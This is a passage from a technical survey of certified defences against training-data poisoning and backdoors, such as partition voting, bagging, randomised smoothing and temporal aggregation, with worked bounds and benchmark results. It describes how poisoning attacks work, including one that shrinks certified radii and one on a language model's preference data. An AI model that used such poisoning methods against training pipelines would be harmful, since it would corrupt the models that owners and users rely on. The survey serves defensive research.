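The theorem also leaves out some of the clean data. Jagielski and colleagues informally read it as limiting the ratio of worst-case error to clean error to 1.25, reasoning that D′ should resemble the rest of the clean data. But D′ consists of the clean points that θ̂ fits, and an attacker can influence which those are. Suppose the data has one feature, x, with 80 clean points at x = 0 whose response is 0, and 20 clean points at x = 1 whose responses are slightly scattered around 0.01. The attacker adds 20 points at x = 1 with a response of exactly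 1. The line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) fits 100 points perfectly, so the global optimum keeps all the poisoned points and discards the 20 clean points at x = 1. The theorem still holds for the other 80 clean points, but the MSE on all the clean data rises from almost zero to about 0.2.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

Most certificates for single predictions guarantee that poison cannot change the prediction, whether or not it is right. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". No amount of poison can change its answers, so it gets a stability certificate for every input, including the positive ones it gets wrong. Certified accuracy excludes those errors, but calculating it requires the true labels, which the owner of a deployed model does not have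 for new inputs.

Balcan and colleagues' learner outputs a label and a level η. It guarantees that the label is correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than a fraction η of the training data and the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, such as linear classifiers.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 training examples and a new input x. It compares the best rule in the class that labels x positive, which makes 5 errors on the training data, with the best rule that labels x negative, which makes 40. If the attacker corrupted at most 39 examples, the true rule makes at most 39 errors on the training data, so it cannot label x negative. The learner can therefore output "positive" with a level of 3.9%.

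Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner can give this guarantee for more inputs. If two rules disagree on x and on 2% of the training examples, an attacker can relabel half of those examples so that the training set is the same whichever rule is true. An attacker who can relabel 1% of the training examples can therefore prevent any learner from telling which label of x is right.

How many inputs this rules out depends on the data. For linear classifiers and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the learner can certify at least

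1 − π√d × (2η + s)

of all inputs, where s is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the data set grows. With nine features, 1% poison and s at 0.1%, that is just over 80%. With as many features as an MNIST image has pixels, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

The assumption about the true rule is also strong, since few real data sets have a perfect rule in a simple class. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to data without one, but the guarantee is weaker because the learner can be wrong about an input if every low-error rule in the class is also wrong about it.

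### How the budget scales with the data

Gao and colleagues studied how large a budget a learner can withstand when the attacker knows the test input and uses the whole budget against it. They too assume that some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. If the budget grows more slowly than the training set, for example as √m for m examples, any class of rules that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with certificates under attack. Their method divides the training data among many models, which vote on the prediction.

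If the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, collecting more data may not help. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, Gao and colleagues prove that such an attacker can drive the expected error towards 100%. Their result is for the worst-case data distribution, so it does not conflict with Balcan and colleagues' 80%, which assumes a particular distribution.

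The result also depends on whether the attacker knows the learner's random choices. Suppose the attacker can replace 100 of a million examples, and the learner secretly picks 100 examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 100 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 1%. An attacker who knew the choice in advance could poison the selected examples. Gao and colleagues use random subsampling to prove that learning is possible against attackers who don't know the random choice. Their method does not certify individual predictions, and the learner has to discard nearly all its data.

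### Certificates for altered test inputs

Many papers on certified robustness concern a different threat, an attacker who alters inputs after training. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a test image and returns the class that the model predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the predictions, no alteration smaller than

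(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ at 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the protected distance is 0.32. This distance describes changes to one test image, and has nothing to do with the number of poisoned training examples.

The proof takes the trained model as given, so poison can shrink the protected distance by changing the model. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack to do this. It makes imperceptible changes to training images of one class, leaves their labels correct, and is optimized to reduce the average protected distance for that class.

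For ships in CIFAR-10, the attack cut the average distance from 0.52 to 0.06. The share of ships that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with any protection fell from 86% to 27%. The victim had trained with added noise, a standard way to prepare a model for smoothing. The average distance fell less with two more elaborate training methods, from 0.59 to 0.38 with one and from 0.50 to 0.27 with the other.

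These robust training methods had looked resistant to poisoning. Poison crafted against ordinary training reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the target class from 93% to less than 1%, but barely affected a model trained with added noise. Mehra and colleagues succeeded by optimising the poison against the robust methods. Each certificate is still true after their attack, since the poisoned model withstands changes up to the certified distance, but that distance is too short to be of much use.

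### Attacks limited in time

A certificate that holds only up to a fixed number of poisoned examples offers little protection when an attacker can post as many as they like. Wang and Feizi instead measure the attacker's budget in time. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. The attacker may insert or remove any number of examples during the attack, but cannot forge the date an example became available.

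Temporal aggregation defends against poisoning by training one model on each month's data and taking a vote among the most recent models. An attack that began eight months ago can affect only the eight newest models. Suppose 24 models vote on the category of a news headline, and of the 16 older ones, 13 predict "politics" and 3 predict "travel". Even if all eight newer models predicted "travel", it would have 11 votes to 13 for "politics", so "politics" is certified against any attack that began within the last eight months.

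Each model can also train on several months of data, but a short attack then affects more models. If each model uses n months, an attack lasting t months can affect t + n − 1 consecutive models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines published by HuffPost between 2012 and 2017. With 24 models, each using one month of data, they certified a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, the best single model chose the right category out of 41 only 54% of the time.

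The proof does not require clean data. If an attack within the time limit could have turned the clean data into the owner's data, an attack within the same limit could reverse the change. A certificate calculated on possibly poisoned data therefore shows that the clean data would have given the same prediction, provided any poisoning stayed within that limit.

Measuring an attack by time also leaves a gap that counting examples would not. An attacker who submits one poisoned headline a month for two years uses very few examples but affects all 24 models. Wang and Feizi note that a defender can limit both the time and the number of examples.

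### Attackers who adapt during training

The certificates so far cover an attacker who fixes the poison before training starts. But some models learn continuously from user submissions, so an attacker can watch how the model responds before choosing the next one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove bounds for this case. At each step, the learner receives one data point, and with probability ε the attacker chooses it from a permitted set. The attacker sees every past state of the model and wants to maximise the long-run average harm.

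Checking every possible strategy would be hopeless, so the proof looks at a single step. Choose any function λ that assigns a number to each possible set of parameters θ, and write θ′ for the parameters after the next update. Suppose that, for every θ and every permitted poisoned point,

harm(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ≤ c.

Then the long-run average harm is at most c, whatever the attacker does. When we sum the inequality over many steps, each λ(θ′) cancels with the λ(θ) of the next step. Only the first and last values remain, and their effect on the average goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

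A running average illustrates the method. Suppose the learner moves its estimate θ a fraction a of the way towards each new number z, so that θ′ = (1 − a)θ + az. Clean numbers lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of 0.5, the attacker supplies 5% of the numbers from the same range, and the harm is θ − 0.5. With λ(θ) = θ/a, the left side of the inequality simplifies to 0.05 × (z − 0.5), where z is now the attacker's number. This is at most 0.025, so no strategy can raise the average estimate by more than that. An attacker who always submits 1 reaches this limit, so the bound is exact and the attacker gains nothing by watching the learner. If the harm were the squared error, watching would help, because the attacker could push the estimate further in whichever direction it had already drifted.

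Bose and colleagues' guarantee covers the average over time, so the model may do worse than the bound at particular moments. Calculating the bound requires knowing the distribution of the clean data, which an online learner rarely knows in advance. They therefore tune the defence on a collection of sample distributions, balancing ordinary performance against the certified bound. A summary by ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, describes a test on 50 bell-shaped distributions. A defence tuned on ten of them estimated the mean considerably better under attack than a learner with no defence.

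ServiceNow suggests the framework could also protect reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training. The paper calculates bounds only for estimating a mean and for two-class linear classifiers.

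## Guarantees from voting among models

The voting used in temporal aggregation also works without dates. If each training example is used to train only a small share of the models, a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes, and the winning prediction stays the same if its lead is large enough. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this to certify individual predictions against an attacker who can insert or delete any training examples.

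### From votes to a certified radius

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k disjoint parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For a new input, let every model vote and return the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

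The hash must depend only on the example itself. If it used the example's position in the file, one insertion near the top could move every later example to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a model's vote could change even if its part did not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

One insertion or deletion changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winner to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by 2. Suppose the winner has a votes and the rival has b. After r changes the winner still has at least a − r, and the rival has at most b + r. The winner stays ahead or level as long as r is no more than

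(a − b) / 2.

If the rival wins ties, the winner must stay strictly ahead, so the limit is (a − b − 1) / 2. The certified radius is the smallest limit over all rivals, rounded down.

Suppose 50 models split their votes 34, 14 and 2 among three classes. Ten insertions or deletions can switch ten votes from the first class to the second, which ties them at 24 each. The prediction therefore survives any 10 such changes if ties go to the first class, and any 9 if they go to the second.

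Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another. The two can fall in different parts, so a radius of 10 covers only five replacements. Changing a label affects only one part if the hash ignores labels, as Levine and Feizi's does.

The proof needs no constraint set and no limit on what the attacker knows. A single enormous poisoned point can ruin one model, but it can change only one vote. The certificate can also cover backdoor attacks, since an image with a trigger is another input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this requires also assuming the trigger would not fool the models if the training data were clean.

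### The cost of many small models

With k models, the radius can never exceed k/2. A large radius therefore needs many models, and each one sees only about 1/k of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi measured the cost:

| Parts | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Budget at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
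| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |

Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 exceed 90% accuracy, so even with 50 parts, accuracy is at least 20 percentage points lower. Going from 50 parts to 250 raises the maximum radius from 25 to 125, but the weaker models' predictions differ more, and the typical radius falls.

The best number of parts depends on how many changes the owner is worried about. At 10 changes, 50 parts give slightly higher certified accuracy than 250 (46.4% against 44.3%), but at 20 changes, 250 parts give much higher certified accuracy than 50 (34.0% against 19.4%).

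MNIST digits are much easier to learn from a few examples. With the training set split into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, a single model was right 77% of the time and the vote was right 95.9%. Half the test images had certificates for 448 changes to the training set.

### Getting more from the same vote

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example switches a vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which makes that switch harder. It splits the data into k × d small parts and gives each part to d of k × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models, but those models now usually disagree with one another.

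In the example above, let d be 32, so that 1,600 models vote 1,088, 448 and 64. The gap is 640. One poisoned example can affect a group of 32 models. If all of them had voted for the winner, it could narrow the gap by 64, just as in DPA. But changing a model that already votes for the runner-up doesn't narrow the gap, and changing one that votes for the third class narrows it by only 1. If every group had the same mix of votes as the whole, each poisoned example could narrow the gap by at most 44.8, and the prediction would survive 14 changes instead of 10. Attackers will target the groups with the most votes for the winner, so the certificate adds up the effects of the worst groups and gives a radius between 10 and 14.

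The measured gains were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Wang and colleagues' certificate was larger than DPA's for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.2 changes. Accuracy on clean data stayed about the same, but training took 32 times as much computation.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses votes for classes that had no chance of winning. The top two classes in the ordinary vote go to a second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

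Suppose 20 of 50 models vote "cat", 14 vote "dog", and 16 split evenly among four other classes. In a plain vote, "cat" leads by 6 and, if it wins ties, still wins after any three models change their votes. If 12 of those 16 models score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the second round 32 to 18, and more than seven models would have to change their votes to overturn the result.

An attacker can also interfere with the first round, either by moving two classes above "cat" or by replacing "dog" with a stronger opponent. Rezaei and colleagues compute a limit for each route and certify the smallest. In this example, moving two classes above "cat" takes more than eight changes. The radius is therefore seven, as long as "cat" beats every other class head to head by at least as much as it beats "dog".

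The run-off needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues also tried it with "boosted" models, training 16 or 32 networks on each part from different random starts and averaging their scores. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, from the two papers. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The budget counts insertions and deletions, and clean accuracy is for the plain vote.

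| Data set and parts | Clean accuracy | Budget | Plain vote | Finite Aggregation | Run-off | Boosted models with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.8 | 100 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| | | 300 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| | | 500 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.2 | 5 | 58.1 | 61.3 | 59.8 | 66.0 |
| | | 10 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 61.5 |
| | | 20 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 47.6 |
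| CIFAR-10, 250 | 55.8 | 10 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| | | 20 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 39.5 |
| | | 50 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 88.8 | 5 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| | | 10 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| | | 20 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 58.4 |

Finite Aggregation's clean accuracy is within 0.3 points of the plain vote's, while the run-off can lower clean accuracy slightly because it also uses models that do badly on the input in question. The run-off helps most at large budgets, where Finite Aggregation's advantage shrinks or reverses. It also takes far less time to train. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, the plain run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

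Nearly all of the headline rise from 19.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-10 at 20 changes comes from the boosted models, which already reached 47.0% with a plain vote. The size of the rise is also odd. Doubling the networks per part from 16 to 32 took the boosted plain vote from 26.0% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 but added less than one point on GTSRB. Until somebody repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment, the smaller gains elsewhere are a better guide to what boosting does.

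All these budgets are small shares of the data. Twenty changes amount to 0.04% of CIFAR-10's training images, and 500 amount to 0.8% of MNIST's. Wang and Feizi note that the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate is often no more than 0.1% of the data set.

Certified accuracy also overstates the damage from any one attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* how to calculate the largest number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change at once. The difference is modest at the smallest budget, a single change. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, Wang and colleagues found that 67.9% of test images had individual certificates at that budget, while accuracy after any one attack was at least 68.8%.

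Known attacks may do much less damage than the certificates allow for. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, an attack manipulated 10% of a language model's preference data. On one of the tested topics, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote among 20 models. A vote among 20 models cannot guarantee robustness to that much poisoned data, so the 1.5% is an empirical estimate.

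### When the attacker can only change labels

Voting works much better if the attacker can flip labels but cannot change the inputs. Every model can then share features learned from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided up. Levine and Feizi's version for this case kept 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and certified half the test images against 392 label flips. In the most extreme case, they gave each model a single label. They sorted the images of MNIST 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels, so each label was in effect a vote on which cluster held which digit. The method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training labels.

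These certificates still assume that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It calculates how many flips it takes to make each model vote for each class, then finds the smallest total number of flips that changes the overall result. If every model in the 34–14–2 vote needed at least three flips, an attacker would need at least 33 flips to change the required 11 votes, and the radius would rise from 10 to at least 32.

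This changes how many parts an owner should use, because the predictions of a model trained on more labels are harder to change. With one type of strongly regularised model on CIFAR-10, 10 parts gave a median radius of 219 flips and 1,000 parts gave 173. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified some CIFAR-10 predictions from a single model, without voting, against 1,000 flips.

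The gains come from comparisons between models of the same type. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 on CIFAR-10, obtained with different models, is higher than 219. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it does not cover attacks that alter or insert images.

Splitting the data is harder when examples depend on one another. In a graph, such as a network of papers that cite each other, a model learns from the links as well as the labels. When only labels were at risk, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) restored clean accuracy to about 70–80% by training further on the models' own predictions. When the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data were too sparse to split into more than about 10 parts, and the method could certify almost nothing against even one change.

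### Random samples and nearest neighbours

Bagging, a much older method, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the same example can reach several models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also yields certificates. Suppose each model trains on s examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a training set of N. If the attacker replaces r of the N, a sample contains at least one poisoned example with probability

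1 − (1 − r/N)^s.

Let p be the share of all possible samples whose models vote for the winner, minus the share whose models vote for the runner-up. Poison can reduce p by at most twice the probability above, so the prediction is safe as long as this maximum reduction is less than p. With 60,000 training examples, samples of 100 and p = 0.8, the radius is 305 replacements. The corresponding formulas give a radius of 353 for an attacker who can only insert examples and 957 for one who can only delete them.

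Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 1,000 models. They limit the chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 test images to at most 0.1%. They also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing something about how the models learn, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to look inside the models to get larger certificates for DPA.

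At a budget of 100 on MNIST, bagging reached 91.1% certified accuracy and DPA reached 92.1%, but a replacement counts as one change in the bagging budget and two in DPA's. For 100 replacements, the comparable DPA figure is therefore 86.5%, its certified accuracy at a budget of 200, which is lower than bagging's. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies more than 46% of test images at a budget of 10, against less than 40% for methods based on random samples. That comparison also mixes the two ways of counting, which favours DPA.

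Some simple classifiers use voting without training many models. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to a new input and returns their most common label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this vote also provides certificates. If every training example within a fixed distance votes, an insertion or deletion changes the gap between the top two labels' vote counts by at most 1. If a fixed number of neighbours vote, an inserted example also pushes another one out, so the gap can change by 2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting guarantees were larger than those of earlier certified defences. The method depends on a good measure of similarity that the attacker cannot poison.

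### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could mean that voting is a poor defence or that no defence could do much better. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured a limit on all defences. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input's label reliably, then no defence with a training set of size N can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples. Beyond that, some attack would make the learner no more likely to give the right label than random guessing. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete training examples.

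Intuitively, a learner needs n clean examples to learn a task. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample of the size the learner needs may not be clean. For instance, if a prediction takes 500 clean examples, a training set of 50,000 should tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones.

Wang and colleagues offer proofs for three simplified tasks:

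- **Matching labels to groups.** The inputs already fall into k clear groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples. The attacker swaps two labels throughout the training set, which affects 2N/k examples on average.
- **Memorising.** There are m unrelated inputs, and the only way to know an input's label is to have seen it. This takes on the order of m examples. The attacker deletes every copy of the target input, which is N/m examples on average.
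- **Bell-shaped classes.** Each of k classes has a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, and the right label is the class whose centre is nearest. The attacker shifts the second-nearest class until its centre is nearer than the right one.

The result for bell-shaped classes is less complete than the others. Let Δ measure how distinguishable the two nearest classes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues show that the attack needs on the order of NΔ/k poisoned examples and that a learner with clean data needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples. The two results match only if that many examples are also enough for the learner, and they are not enough when Δ is small.

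Suppose two classes have one feature, and an input is closer to one centre than the other by only 0.01 standard deviations. Estimating the centres that precisely takes on the order of 10,000 clean examples per class, so the conjecture suggests that about 0.01% poison is enough for an attack to succeed. But if the defender uses each class's median as its centre, an attacker has to add about 0.8% poison to a class to move its median by 0.01 standard deviations. The conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for inputs this close to a tie.

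If the conjecture is right in general, voting is close to the best possible defence. An owner can divide N examples into N/n parts of n examples each. If each model then favours the right label by a fixed margin, the vote tolerates a fixed fraction of N/n changes, which matches the limit up to a constant factor. That constant can still matter a great deal in practice, since a margin of 20 percentage points gives a radius of only a tenth of N/n. The argument also assumes that the owner has the most data-efficient learner possible, and nobody knows what that is for real images.

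The way to strengthen a vote, then, is to use models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how the models trained, mainly by improving data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the new models needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could split the data into more parts. At a similar certified accuracy, the budget that DPA tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

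The conjecture also implies that any defence much stronger than DPA must contain a more efficient learner. Nearest-neighbour voting tolerated far more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable, which seemed to contradict this, but the advantage came from its features rather than its way of voting. It compared images by the directions of their edges, a hand-designed feature that needs no training. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's models the same features, DPA became about as robust.

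The conjecture could be too pessimistic for attackers who can only add data. Many real attackers are limited in this way. Someone who posts images online or reports spam as legitimate mail usually can't delete other people's examples. The proof for memorising uses only deletion, and a limit on what defences can withstand from a stronger attacker does not automatically apply to a weaker one.

In the memorising task, however, insertion does nearly as much damage as deletion. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 50,000 training examples, or about 50 copies of each input. An attacker who can delete examples removes the target's 50 copies, while one who can only insert them adds 50 copies with one particular wrong label, so that the learner can't tell which 50 are genuine. Insertion is somewhat less effective because the learner only has to choose between two labels, and is right about half the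 time, instead of guessing among all of them. More generally, if two possible versions of a task differ in only a small share of their examples, the attacker can make their training sets look alike by adding to each the examples typical of the other.

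## Guarantees from random noise and differential privacy

Voting defences limit how many models a poisoned example can affect. A learner can instead let each example affect every model but add enough random noise that a small change to the data makes little difference. Randomised smoothing, originally a defence for test inputs, can apply this noise to the training data and certify the most likely prediction. Differential privacy was developed to protect personal data. It limits how much one example can change the probabilities of a learner's outputs.

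### Smoothing the training data

To smooth against poisoning, treat training and prediction as one function, which takes a training set and a new input and returns a label. Then:

1. Add random noise to the training set.
2. Train a model on the noisy copy and record its prediction for the new input.
3. Repeat with fresh noise many times, and return the most common prediction.

The noise hides small differences between training sets. Suppose every label is 0 or 1, and the learner flips each one with probability 40%. An example labelled 1 keeps that label with probability 60%. If an attacker changes the label to 0, the noise flips it back to 1 with probability 40%. Any particular noisy training set is therefore at most 60/40 = 1.5 times as likely with one version of the data as with the other. If the attacker changes r labels, the factor is at most 1.5^r. The learner trains the models only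 on noisy data, so the probability of any prediction can grow by at most the same factor.

Suppose there are two classes and the losing one has a 10% share of the predictions. Changing three labels can raise that share to at most 10% × 1.5³, or 34%, so the prediction stays the same. Changing four could raise it to 51%, so this argument gives a certified radius of three. The argument holds regardless of how the models learn.

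### Certificates for label flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get a larger radius from the same noise. The factor of 1.5 is the worst ratio that a noisy label can produce, and they use the average of its logarithm instead. Write q for the probability that the learner flips a label and p for the winning class's share of the predictions. With two classes, the prediction is safe from r changed labels if

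r × (1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ × ln(4p(1 − p)).

The left side measures how much the two noisy data sets differ, and the right side grows with the winner's lead. With q at 40% and p at 90%, the radius is six instead of three. A slower, exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips as this formula.

More noise makes the data sets harder to tell apart, but it also makes the models worse and shrinks the winner's lead. With little noise, p has to be extremely close to 1, and sampling cannot establish that. Even if 1,000 sampled models all agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 99.3%.

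Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear model fitted by least squares. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and the model predicts class 1 if the sum is at least ½. The weights α depend only on the features, so the learner can calculate them once. When it flips labels at random, the sum becomes a sum of independent random numbers. A standard result, the Chernoff inequality, then limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of ½. The learner never has to train a noisy model, and the certificate is deterministic. The features must come from other data or from a method that ignores labels, because an attacker could otherwise corrupt them too.

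The method worked well on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. Simple attacks on an undefended model changed more than 99% of its test predictions with at most 23 label flips each. With q at 0.01%, the smoothed model correctly classified 81.3% of test images and certified those predictions against 23 flips. By the formula above, such a certificate requires the losing class to have a probability of less than 1 in 10^184, which is too small to verify by sampling models.

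On CIFAR-10, using features learned without labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 label flips (0.35% of the training labels). Levine and Feizi's voting defence against label attacks later reached 392 flips at the same certified accuracy. On MNIST 1–7, the smoothed model's clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own defence, and the damage came reasonably close to the certified limit, so the certificates were not very loose.

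### Noise on the training images

A backdoor attacker changes images as well as labels. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image. Write δᵢ for the pattern the attacker added to image i and ‖δᵢ‖ for its size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If the two most common classes receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the predictions, the prediction is safe as long as

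√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The right side is the same as for smoothed test inputs, but the left side now adds up the changes to the whole training set. When σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.64, which covers a pattern of size 0.1 in up to 41 images. A change of one pixel from black to white in a single image has size 1, which exceeds the limit.

The certificate guarantees that the model gives an image containing the trigger the same label as it would if the attacker had not altered the training images. It does not cover changed training labels, which remain in the data in both cases.

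Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on very little data, about 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. They tested only images on which a backdoor of size 0.1 had fooled an ordinary model. With a one-pixel trigger, certified accuracy was 23.5% on MNIST, 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on ImageNette. The smoothed models actually classified about 40% of these images correctly on each data set. On MNIST, a filter with no guarantee did better, at 64.3%.

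The models had learned from noisy images, so they did badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore added a fixed noise pattern to every test image, using a hash of each model's parameters to generate its pattern. This raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80% at small radii on ImageNette.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) combines noise with bagging. It trains each model on a small random sample and randomly replaces some feature values, and labels if necessary. The certificate allows an attacker to change up to s features in each poisoned example and, in backdoor attacks, up to s features of the test input.

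The added noise helps most when the attacker can change only a few features of each training example. When the attacker could change one pixel in each of 1% of the MNIST training images, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 46.2%, while plain bagging's was zero. When the attacker could change every pixel in 0.53% of the images, plain bagging did better, with 61.5% against 56.7% for BagFlip's best setting. In both comparisons, the attacker could not change the test image.

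Zhang and colleagues also compared how well BagFlip and RAB defend against one-pixel backdoors. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip's certified accuracy at telling handwritten 0s from 1s was 96.5%, while RAB's was zero. However, BagFlip's certified radius for backdoors was almost zero on the full CIFAR-10 data set and the EMBER malware data.

Training 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, about as long as other methods that train 1,000 models. Calculating the radius took another two hours, compared with 85 before Zhang and colleagues found an approximation that keeps the calculation sound. The confidence level covers a fixed number of predictions, after which the owner has to train new models.

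### Removing the noise before training

Models trained on very noisy images are inaccurate, so in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add noise to the training images and then remove it with a diffusion model before training. A diffusion model is a generative model trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. The certificate still holds because the diffusion model receives only noisy images, so denoising counts as part of training. The certificate covers targeted clean-label attacks, which make small changes to training images and none to the test image.

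Training the 10,000 CIFAR-10 models takes 1.7 days on one processor, at 15 seconds each. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

The other experiments used only one or a few trained models per attack, so their results are empirical estimates. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, light denoising cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy barely changed. When the victim trained from scratch, the success rate of one version of gradient matching fell from 65% to 9%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Light denoising raised the success rate of one backdoor attack from 40.5% to 66.5%, but heavier denoising lowered it to 19.5%.

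Hong and colleagues found an extremely large gap between their certificates and known attacks. Even where they could certify nothing, the attacks failed. They suggest that the attacks are weak or the certificates are loose.

Part of the gap arises because changes add up across images. The attacks altered up to 500 images by at least 3.5 each, measured the same way as for RAB. For 500 images, the combined size is at least 3.5 × √500, or about 78. With the heaviest noise tested (σ = 1), the certified radius could not exceed about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence, even if all 10,000 models agreed, so no certificate of this kind could cover these attacks.

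| Method | What the attacker may change | Models trained | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Training labels | No noisy models | CIFAR-10: 50% at 175 flips |
| RAB | Training images and the test image, by small amounts | 1,000, or 200 for ImageNette | CIFAR-10: 24.5% of images that had fooled an ordinary model, for a pattern of size 0.1 |
| BagFlip | A few features of each poisoned example, and of the test input for backdoors | 1,000 | MNIST: 46.2% with one pixel changed in 1% of training images and none in the test image |
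| Diffusion denoising | Training images, by small amounts | 10,000 | CIFAR-10: at most the clean accuracy of 58% to 92%, falling as the radius grows |

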